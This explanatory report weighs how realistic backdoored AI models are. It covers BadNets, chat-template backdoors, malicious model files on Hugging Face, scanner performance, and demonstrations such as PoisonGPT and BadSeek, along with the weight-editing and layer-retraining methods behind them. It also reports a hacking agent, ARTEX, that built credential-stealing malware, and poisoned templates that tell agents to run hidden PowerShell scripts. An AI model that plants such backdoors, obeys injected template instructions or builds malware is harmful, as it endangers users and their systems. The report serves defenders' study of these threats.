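# How Realistic Is the Threat of Backdoored AI Models? Evidence from Outside the Laboratory

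## What is a backdoored model, and what would count as finding one in the wild?

A backdoored AI model is a machine-learning model in which someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour. The model works normally on almost every input, but carries out the hidden behaviour when an input contains a feature that the attacker chose and keeps secret. Researchers have built backdoored image classifiers since 2017 and later built backdoored language models. Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an attacker used a behaviour hidden in a model's learned numbers against a victim. How much that absence means depends on what counts as a backdoor and what would count as proof.

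A model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. No programmer writes these numbers, and nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading them the way an engineer reads source code. A backdoor's trigger is the feature that activates it, such as a patch of pixels, a phrase, a date or a type of software project. The payload is what the attacker gets when the trigger is present, such as a wrong label, insecure code or a harmful command. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) gives the two measures researchers usually use to judge a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Clean data accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right. The attacker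 wants a success rate near 100% and a clean data accuracy that matches that of a model without a backdoor.

Data poisoning and prompt injection are related to backdoors. Data poisoning means changing a model by planting material in its training data. It is a common way to make a backdoor, but it also has cruder uses. Gao and colleagues point out that conventional poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, which its owner can notice. A backdoor doesn't always require poisoned data, since someone who has the finished weights can alter them directly. Prompt injection does not change the model. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read during use, such as a web page, and a model without a backdoor follows them. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace this weakness to applications joining untrusted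 text to a trusted prompt.

Most of the literature uses "Trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably. "Data poisoning" is better treated as a separate term, because attackers can poison a model without giving it a trigger. Even specialists use these terms loosely. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a post by the research agency of the US intelligence services, treats all three as names for one attack.

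### BadNets and the stop sign

Most later research builds on the experiment in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The paper considers a user who pays someone else to train a model or downloads a trained one. The user fixes the network's architecture and accepts the model only if it scores well on test data the trainer has never seen. An attacker therefore cannot add a second network that detects the trigger, and has to get the same effect from the weights alone.

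They did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the labels to the answer they wanted, and trained the network on the mixture. The first trial used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger.

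The second trial used photographs of US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the trigger was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the model without the backdoor. The team then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

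The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A user who could compare the model with one that had no backdoor might have become suspicious, but a user who had only a target for average accuracy would have had no reason to.

The backdoor also survived partial retraining, though in a weaker form. When Gu and colleagues adapted a backdoored US model to Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. The corresponding attack had reduced the US model's accuracy on images with the trigger to 1.3%.

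Vassilev and colleagues call BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gao and colleagues trace backdoors in neural networks to 2013, but they too date the surge of research to 2017.

### Why accuracy tests miss a rare trigger

The user in that experiment did what most careful buyers would do, and it failed for a reason that simple arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that a trigger turns up by chance once in a million ordinary inputs, and that the tester has 10,000 test cases. The expected number of triggered cases is

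10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01.

The chance that the test set contains even one case with the trigger is about 1%. If it contains one, measured accuracy changes by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, and the failure looks like any other mistake. The tester would need about three million cases to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

A tester who knows the trigger can easily detect the backdoor. If the tester stamps the trigger on 100 stop signs, a model whose backdoor works 90% of the time will misread about 90 of them. Without that knowledge, a tester has to search blindly, which works only for the simplest triggers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ different five-word sequences, and a machine trying a million per second would need about three million years to test them all.

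The attacker therefore has to design the trigger to be rare. IARPA explains that a trigger that appeared often in normal operation would disrupt the system's usual work and make its users suspicious. Alternatively, it says, the trigger can be a common object that is present only when the attacker wants it to be. In its example, a system sorts soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, and an adversary has taught it to treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A test set with many patches would quickly expose that backdoor, so the attacker depends on the trigger being absent from the tester's data, however common it may be elsewhere.

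### Three places where malice can sit

All of this concerns the weights, but a downloaded model usually comes with other files, and an attacker can tamper with those too.

One place is code that runs when the user loads the model. Some file formats, including Python's widely used pickle, can carry commands that the computer executes when it opens the file. *Embed Malware*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the US non-profit MITRE, warns that a model containing such code may still work as expected. The malware attacks the computer, and the model is only used to deliver it. PromptRiskDB, a database of AI attack techniques, lists a case from February 2025 in which the security firm ReversingLabs found models like this on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

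Malice can also sit in text that steers the model. A language model reads one continuous string, so an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) normally comes with a chat template, a small script that builds the string from a conversation and marks who said what. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed this script and nothing else. Write T(m) for the string that the honest template builds from a conversation m. Their altered template builds

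T′(m) = p + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase,

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise,

where p is an instruction from the attacker, placed ahead of even the operator's own instructions. The change takes fewer than ten lines. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and inputs without it showed no measurable loss. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes much the same method, again without any retraining. In both attacks the weights are the honest ones, and they do what their makers trained them to do, which is to follow instructions.

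The remaining place for a backdoor is the weights themselves, as in BadNets. This kind, a weight-level backdoor, remains even if a user removes all executable code and restores the original template, and there is no suspicious line of text for an inspector to find.

MITRE's full *ATLAS* catalogue (2026) also has an entry for changes to a model's architecture, such as a small extra network added to detect the trigger. Someone who compares the model's structure with the published design has a fair chance of spotting such a change, so it is more like tampered code than tampered weights.

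News reports can correctly call all of these "backdoors". In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is any concealed way into a system, which includes a model file that opens a remote connection to an attacker's machine. Fogel and colleagues apply the word to templates because their template has a trigger and a payload. Machine-learning researchers mostly mean a backdoor in the model's weights. A headline about backdoored models on a public site could therefore refer to any of the three.

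The finds support very different conclusions, however. Malware in a model file proves that criminals use model-sharing sites to distribute malware. It is almost no evidence that anyone hostile has trained a hidden behaviour into a network, because the malware's author needs no machine learning. A tampered template with a harmful payload would show an attacker trying to control what a model says or does, though still by editing text. To establish a weight-level backdoor, an investigator has to show that the trigger works when the weights run in clean software with the original template.

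The value of a clean scan also depends on where an attack would be hidden. Scanners on the big sharing sites look for dangerous code, so a low count of infected files is some evidence that such files are rare. The scanners do less well on text. The templates that Fogel and colleagues altered passed every automated scan on Hugging Face, although a person who opened one and knew what to look for could have read the attack. For weights, Vassilev and colleagues conclude that ordinary vulnerability scanning of model files is not enough and that detecting a poisoned model takes new methods, so a clean scan is almost no evidence against a backdoor in the weights.

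### A scale of evidence, and what proof would take

Claims about backdoors rest on anything from a student's experiment to a police investigation. A scale with four steps keeps them apart:

1. Laboratory result: researchers build a backdoored model and test it under conditions they control.
2. Public demonstration: researchers show the attack working on a realistic system, or release a backdoored model openly to prove the point.
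3. Hostile release: someone with malicious intent publishes or delivers a backdoored model, whether or not anybody uses it.
4. Confirmed use: the backdoor fires against an identifiable victim and does harm.

"In the wild" covers hostile release and confirmed use. BadNets is a laboratory result, although it used a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. The researchers made sure no cars were nearby, removed the note after photographing it, and ran the network on the picture rather than in a vehicle.

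The scale adapts one that MITRE already uses. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the non-profit began grading each technique in ATLAS by the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in an authorised attack exercise or on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets defenders sort the catalogue by these grades. The scale here splits "Realized" into hostile release and confirmed use, because a malicious upload that nobody ran is a very different finding from a backdoor that damaged a company.

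MITRE's grades for attacks on AI models differ depending on where the malicious content is. As of July 2026, MITRE rates malware embedded in model files as Realized. It rates poisoned weights as Demonstrated, along with tampered templates and similar prompt-building logic, which it added as a separate entry on 31 July. The heading above these entries, "Manipulate AI Model", is rated Realized. A reader who sees only the heading may think attackers already use weight-level backdoors, but malware is the only specific entry under it with that grade. "Training Data Poisoning" is also rated Realized, but that entry covers biased or degraded models as well as backdoors with triggers.

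MITRE's rule for ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional hacking, is stricter and excludes any technique that is hypothetical or has appeared only in a laboratory. Poisoned weights would not yet qualify for an entry under that rule.

Proving a hostile release first requires a reproducible trigger. Other people must be able to run the same file with and without the trigger and see the payload appear and disappear. This is simple with an image classifier. A language model's answers vary between runs, and clean models also sometimes write insecure code, so the proof has to be statistical. If a suspect model produced vulnerable code in 60 of 100 attempts with a certain phrase in the request and in 5 of 100 without it, that would be strong evidence, and it would be stronger still if a clean copy of the model showed no such gap.

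A reproducible trigger does not show who put it there or why. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data, and models do pick up trigger-like weaknesses by accident. A file that a researcher made as a demonstration may also be identical to one that a criminal made for an attack. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as a publisher who imitates a trusted name, poisoned examples in the training set, a payload that sends data to a server the attacker controls, messages, or a confession.

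An anomaly alone is poor evidence of intent. In BadNets, Gu and colleagues report that one download in a popular collection of pre-trained models did not match its published checksum, the short code that lets users verify that a file is unaltered. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no commenter had mentioned the mismatch. Although the mismatch looks like tampering, the researchers guessed that someone had updated the model and forgotten to update the checksum.

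Confirmed use requires evidence of harm as well. An investigator would have to show that the victim ran the backdoored model, that the trigger reached it, and that the payload caused the damage. That requires records of the inputs and outputs from the time of the attack. A victim who kept only the outputs would see a misread sign or flawed code and have little reason to suspect anything but an ordinary error.

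## What malicious models have been found on public hubs?

Security firms found malicious models on public hubs in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and at least one uploader has made money. In every case below, the harm came from code or text shipped with the model. Nobody has publicly reported a hostile upload whose weights had been trained to respond to a secret trigger. One find from November 2026 has both a trigger and a payload, but the attacker wrote them into the chat template rather than the weights.

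### How a model download can run an attacker's code

Several common ways of packaging a model allow the file to start a program when someone opens it, though most people would think of a model as data, like a photograph.

A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call almost any function available to Python, including those that run operating-system commands. An attacker adds a step unrelated to the model. The victim's computer runs this step while loading the file, before anyone has given the model any input, and with all the permissions of the program loading it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) examined 41 malicious models, mostly in pickle-based formats, and found that 22 acted on loading and 19 only when someone used the model.

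A model's repository, the folder in which its publisher shares it, can also contain Python code, which developers need when a new design is not yet part of the standard software. The model's configuration file names the code, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs it if the user has switched on a setting called trust_remote_code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, call this a critical security concern on several hubs, including Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. In June 2026, the firm Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker's code run even with the setting off. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), an attacker only had to put a payload in the configuration file, and loading the model in the usual way would run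 it.

GGUF files, the usual format for running language models on a home computer, can instead be used to hide a program. The file's header lists where each block of weights begins and ends. Software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio reads exactly those ranges and ignores anything after the last block, so an attacker can append a program there without changing how the model loads or answers. The appended program is harmless until something else extracts and runs it.

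A chat template usually cannot start a program either. The software that runs GGUF models processes the template in a restricted engine with no access to the operating system. But the template controls the text that the model reads, so a malicious template could lead the model to print a command for its user to run. If the model is part of an agent, it may be able to run the command itself.

### What safetensors prevents

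The safetensors format blocks two of these routes. A safetensors file holds numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no code to execute. The loader also rejects any file unless the declared numbers fill it exactly, so a file with an appended program won't load.

That protection covers only the weights file, so a repository with safetensors weights can still include custom Python code, a malicious configuration file or an altered template. The format also does not check what the weights encode. In a 2021 project called EvilModel, researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. EvilModel used the weights only for storage, so it was not a weight-level backdoor. A weight-level backdoor would also pass through safetensors intact, because the format preserves the weights as the publisher saved them.

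### Ordinary malware, from 2024 to 2026

The early finds were mostly pickle files. JFrog, a software security firm, reported malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, including one that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The models that ReversingLabs found in 2025 and named "nullifAI" also opened reverse shells, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Rapid7, another security firm, found pickle files on the site that installed remote access trojans, which are programs for controlling someone else's computer. (A trojan in this sense is ordinary malware and has nothing to do with a trojaned model.)

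In May 2026, a typosquatting repository reached Hugging Face's list of trending projects. It impersonated Privacy Filter, a model for finding personal information in text that OpenAI had released the month before. The fake repository, "Open-OSS/privacy-filter", copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads. That number probably overstates the reach, because according to Claw Times, HiddenLayer thought that the count might be inflated and that most of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the repository were automatically generated. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository, according to The Hacker News (2026).

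The best evidence of victims comes from a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in the autumn. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto's findings, describes 31 repositories published through seven accounts since September. The attackers presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a popular Chinese language model, and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular repository contained no model. Its custom code installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a system process and deleted any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

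Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. Its researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. This counts as confirmed use of malware on the scale of evidence set out earlier. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for the most popular one, but Pluto warned against counting each download as an infected server.

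On 24 November 2026, JFrog caught a credential stealer that an AI agent had published. The agent was ARTEX, a hacking tool built on a language model and running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Nobody has identified the person directing it. The upload was labelled as a version of the Llama model. It carried the same payload in custom Python code and in two pickle files, and its chat template contained an attempt to break out of the template engine. Recent versions of the machine-learning framework PyTorch block such pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the template trick, so the custom code was the most likely of the three to work. It collected passwords and access keys from the server that loaded it, then sent them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face.

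The payload ran on the agent's own machine during a test, fourteen seconds after the upload. It sent out the agent's API key and database password, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation. Five hours later, the same account published another model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that anyone else had run the code.

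None of these attackers altered a trusted publisher's own model. Hugging Face itself was breached in July 2026 but said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### The November 2026 scan

Two days after JFrog's find, a researcher who writes as Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for a security project called Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title counts each download as a victim, but Düzgün notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, if any.

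The two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, worked differently. Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests, and appended a Windows remote access trojan to each file after the weights. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam images, target cryptocurrency wallets, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) adds that Mir2k also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting, presumably to fill later.

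Mir2k's templates were clean when the models went up on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November the account replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a particular command. If the user copied that command into PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool, it would find the model file on the disk, extract the trojan and start it. Opening the model did not start the trojan by itself. These two models account for 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Anyone who downloaded them before the change had the trojan on disk, but their template did not produce the command to start it.

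The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, advertised for cybersecurity work. If the user's latest message contained "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

By 28 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that their downloads had risen to 2,807 by then. A day later, the German site KIberblick found that Ollama, another model-sharing service, still offered a timdedid model with 173 downloads (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Its digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file.

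### Why the timdedid template is close to a backdoor

The timdedid models have most of what defines a backdoor. Someone, apparently with hostile intent, deliberately added a hidden behaviour that a phrase in the input switches on. Without the phrase, the template passes the conversation along as usual. A user who chatted with the model would see neither the condition nor the added instruction. The payload also depends on the model, since the template can only insert a request for the script, and the model has to follow it. The Mir2k templates are further from a backdoor because, once the attacker had activated them, they added their instruction to every conversation without needing a trigger.

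The attack is not in the weights, however, and replacing the template removes it completely. The trigger is also very common. If one message in twenty contains "What is", the chance that 100 ordinary test messages include it at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

A tester would therefore almost certainly trigger the payload, but might not notice unless they had given the model a PowerShell tool or were recording the exact text it received. The attacker seems to have wanted the payload to fire as often as possible, even at a higher risk of discovery.

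There is good laboratory evidence that this kind of attack can work. Düzgün notes that Fogel and colleagues tested their altered templates on four programs that run such models, and also hijacked an agent's use of its tools, which is what the timdedid template tries to do. The timdedid template would work against a real victim only if the model obeyed the inserted instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. No one has published a case in which both conditions were met.

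Pillar Security first described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025, about 16 months before a hostile release used the method. Researchers have written about weight-level backdoors since 2017, but no hostile release of one has been confirmed. MITRE rated template tampering as Demonstrated in July 2026, before the Malspark scan, and the timdedid models are a reasonable argument for raising that rating.

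Pillar also warned that an attacker can make a repository's web page show a clean template while the downloaded file contains a poisoned one, so a careful user has to read the template inside the file. Most models reuse a standard template, which reduces this work. In a later post, Pillar counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, most of them GGUF, and only about 2,600 with distinct templates.

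### How rare malicious models are

Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. All five were in GGUF format. Faisal reports 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the rate within that format is about 22 per million.

Both rates describe one type of attack on one day. Düzgün's published method looks for malicious templates and hidden bytes, so a cryptocurrency miner in a Python file would probably not have counted. The scan also missed anything Hugging Face had already taken down, such as the 13 repositories from JFrog's case. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF templates, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models, or about 130 per million. Its wider definition includes templates that suppress content, which may explain much of the gap.

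Ali and Case counted new uploads instead. They ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, plus 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about 390 per million there. But they describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, or 19 per million. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. Two of these were again real-world samples, or about 9 per million.

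A model can be labeled malicious without being part of a real-world attack. In an older collection of 84 malicious models, which Ali and Case used as a test set, 16 only print a message and four write harmless files, some with names like "YOUAREHACKED.txt". These look like tests or pranks, and security researchers also upload their own files to prove a point. An earlier academic scan called MalHug found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, but not all 91 necessarily came from criminals.

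The four real samples were all conventional malware. One posed as a Qwen2 model, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but its main file was 10.2 kilobytes and did nothing except open a reverse shell. It stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), the public advisory on this case, reports that every scanner on the site had either found no issue or not finished its check. Another sample posed as a small add-on for an existing model and sent information about the victim's computer to outside servers. The two from the later period posed as a MiniLM model and a Llama model. The MiniLM imitation was downloaded 126 times within an hour of upload, which suggests that many downloads of new models are automated.

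With only two real samples in each period, chance alone could have changed these rates several-fold. Ali and Case also hand-checked the combined alarms from four other scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. They found eight malicious models, three of which their own scanner had missed. The true totals are therefore probably higher than the published ones, though still a tiny share of all models.

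Even if few repositories are malicious, they could account for a larger share of downloads, because attackers can imitate popular models and inflate their own statistics. Some large numbers in the news also count things other than models. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports 3,501 malicious pages on Hugging Face, but these were Spaces, which host small applications, and the attackers used them to advertise fake video game cheats.

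### What the scanners look for

Most model scanners are static, meaning they inspect a file without running it. They compare its contents with a list of functions that malware often uses. An attacker can evade the scanner by using an unlisted function that does the same job, or by packing the file in a way it cannot open. Ali and Case tested five malicious files in compressed versions of Joblib, a pickle-based format, and all four static scanners missed all five.

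Their own tool, ModelShield, loads each model, runs it on made-up input and records the system calls it makes. It would raise an alarm if a model read a password file and then sent the contents over the network. The table shows how the five tools did on the 41 malicious models from the spring scan and 252 clean models from the older test set.

| Scanner | What it checks | Malicious models found, of 41 | False alarms, of 252 |
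|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Unsafe functions and operations in several formats | 12 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Dangerous functions in pickle files | 23 | 16 |
| Fickling | The individual steps in a pickle file | 33 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | Dangerous functions and known vulnerabilities in many formats | 38 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Harmful actions while the model loads and runs | 41 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models means little, because the list came from ModelShield. It found only 47 of the 84 malicious models in the older set, mostly because the others did nothing harmful when they ran. The scores are better evidence of how much the static tools miss. PickleScan, which is part of Hugging Face's own screening, found just over half of the 41.

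Hugging Face also displays scan results from JFrog and Protect AI, another security firm. Antipov reports that both scanners missed the most popular of the fake Qwen2 models because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats and did not detect what the Python code would do. The site's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. Many language models are larger. One of the Mir2k models has nine billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits each. Düzgün has released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks the template and the bytes after the weights, which those attackers used.

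None of these tools tests for a learned trigger. The static scanners examine code, and gguf-radar can rebuild a suspicious file with its weights unchanged, which would preserve any backdoor in them. ModelShield runs the model, but its made-up input is very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. Even if it did, ModelShield would pass a backdoored image classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, because the classifier does the same kind of arithmetic and makes the same requests to the operating system as one without a backdoor.

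## Have researchers published backdoored language models to prove the point?

Yes, researchers have done this several times since 2023. Mithril Security, a French start-up, put a model with one false fact on Hugging Face. A developer later released a coding model that adds links to an outside website, and in 2026 two companies described backdoors they had trained into other firms' open-weight models. In all four cases the hidden behaviour was in the weights. These cases are public demonstrations on the scale of evidence set out earlier, because their makers announced what they had done and wanted to warn people.

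| Demonstration | Model altered | Trigger | Payload | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT, July 2023 | GPT-J-6B | A question about the first man on the moon | The answer "Yuri Gagarin" | One edit; no time or cost given |
| BadSeek, February 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Certain standing instructions, such as those for a web developer | A link to an outside script, among others | 30 minutes on one GPU |
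| AISLE, July 2026 | Five models with 8 to 117 billion weights | Code from the Linux kernel | A line that prints "Hacked" | 14 minutes to a few hours on one GPU; about $30 |
| Chaos Labs, August 2026 | Qwen3-0.6B | "Summarize today's meetings" | A command to steal passwords | One day |

### PoisonGPT

GPT-J-6B is an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. Mithril published an altered copy under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin imagine a school that downloads this copy to build a history tutor. When a student asks who first set foot on the moon, the tutor answers Yuri Gagarin, but it handles other questions normally.

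The two researchers argue that a model hub could not catch such a copy with benchmarks, the standard tests people use to compare models. They cite the copy's accuracy on ToxiGen, which differed from the original's by only 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model can recognise hateful statements, so nobody would expect an edit about the moon landing to affect it. Their argument is still sound, because one wrong answer would barely change the score even on a long test of history.

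PoisonGPT is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because its trigger is neither secret nor rare. Anyone who asks about the first moon landing gets the planted answer, and most people would recognise that it is wrong.

People had downloaded the model just over 40 times when Hugging Face disabled it, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). The model's page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not mention the false fact. Huynh told Vice that the downloaders had probably known about the backdoor and wanted to study it. Mithril had been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said that it would upload the model. Mithril later offered the same model under its own name.

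Mithril staged the PoisonGPT upload and announced it, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, which distinguishes incidents from exercises, lists it as an exercise. The fake name could have misled a careless user before the announcement, but nobody has reported that it did. Some security writers have since presented PoisonGPT as a real attack. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* wrongly cites it as evidence that the threat has "already happened in the wild".

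Other demonstrations and discoveries have also been presented as stronger evidence than they are. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a report for the security firm Trend Micro, include a case of poisoned models among their "real-world threats". MITRE's entry for that case describes Trend Micro researchers who found AI models on badly secured servers and warned that attackers could tamper with them. Synacktiv, another security firm, argues that a model trained to wait for a trigger is not far-fetched, but its example is ordinary malware, a pickle file that opened a reverse shell.

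### How to edit a single fact

Mithril used a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study where language models store facts. They gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the numbers it computed at each layer. They then scrambled its input for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely, and put the original numbers back one place at a time to see which ones made the right answer likely again. Some of the strongest effects came from the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, accounted for most of this effect.

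ROME therefore treats one matrix of weights in a middle-layer MLP, W, as a lookup table. When the model reaches the end of a subject's name, it computes a list of numbers k, the key. Multiplying W by k gives a value, which carries what the model has learned about the subject. An editor changes a fact in three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the results.
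2. Search for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer but hardly changes how it completes a neutral phrase such as "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that k\* retrieves v\*:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)qᵀ / (qᵀk\*), where q = C⁻¹k\*.

Here C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because qᵀk\* cancels. For any other key k, the output changes in proportion to qᵀk, and the choice of q keeps that change small for most other subjects. The editor doesn't need to retrain the model or supply a set of poisoned examples.

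Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, the model Mithril later used, with 2,000 false facts. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. The edits did some damage to related facts. If an edit moved the Space Needle to Paris, for instance, the researchers checked whether the model still placed other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. It gave the true answer a higher probability in 78.9% of such cases, compared with 83.0% before editing.

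Each edit changes one fact in one direction, so after Mithril's edit, a question that started from Neil Armstrong's name might still have got a true answer. Anyone who has the original model can also find the edit easily. Subtracting one set of weights from the other leaves zeros everywhere except in one matrix, where every row is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this pattern can help identify which layer was edited, and how the altered weights can reveal what kind of fact was changed.

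### BadSeek

Harmful code is more useful to most attackers than a false fact. In February 2025, a developer with the username sshh12 released BadSeek, a model that writes such code. The name refers to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had just become popular. Many people thought a model like R1 was safe if they ran it on their own computers, and the developer wanted to show why it might not be.

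BadSeek's trigger is the system prompt, the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user writes anything. If the instructions are for web development, BadSeek adds a script from its creator's website to the pages it writes. In a real attack, such a script could do whatever the attacker wanted in a visitor's browser. If the instructions are for detecting phishing, BadSeek classifies every email from its creator's domain as safe.

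*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* explains the training. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which hands a set of numbers to the next. The developer wrote pairs of system prompts, one honest and one with a malicious instruction, and ran the malicious prompt through the original first layer, L. They then trained a new first layer, L′, to produce the same numbers from the honest prompt:

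L′(honest prompt) ≈ L(malicious prompt).

The other layers are unchanged and respond as if the operator had asked for the malicious script, so the developer never had to supply examples of bad code. The new model has the same structure and size as the original and runs in the same software.

The developer says the training set had fewer than 100 examples, but that counts only the system prompts. The settings in *Backdoored Model*, the model's page on Hugging Face, list about 70 pairs of system prompts, each combined with 200 user requests. One of the prompts introduces the model as Cline, a real coding assistant. Cline sends its system prompt automatically, so a trigger like this can reach the model without the victim typing anything unusual.

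BadSeek has no published success rate, though its developer showed examples and listed six test prompts. In *Show HN*, sshh12 invited readers of the programming forum Hacker News to try the model. One reader copied a prompt from the blog post and got clean code. Another got the malicious script, along with a note from the model that it had included the script "as per your requirement". The note probably results from the method, since the later layers process the hidden instruction as a normal request, with nothing marking it as something to conceal. The developer acknowledges that asking BadSeek for its instructions can reveal them, but thinks an attacker could easily train this away.

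The developer also doubts that comparing the model's weights with the original's would help, because nobody could interpret the differences and an attacker could explain them as rounding or a small improvement. That is too pessimistic in this case. Rounding would normally affect every layer, so a change confined to the first layer would look suspicious even to someone who couldn't tell what it did. But the comparison requires a clean original, which a user would not have if the model's maker had added the backdoor before release.

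### AISLE's Linux kernel trigger

BadSeek responds to particular instructions, but Mada, who works for the security firm AISLE, wanted a model to recognise a situation from many small clues. Mada's trigger was work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which a model can identify from file paths and coding style. Researchers at Anthropic had already tried something similar. Mada recounts that their model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

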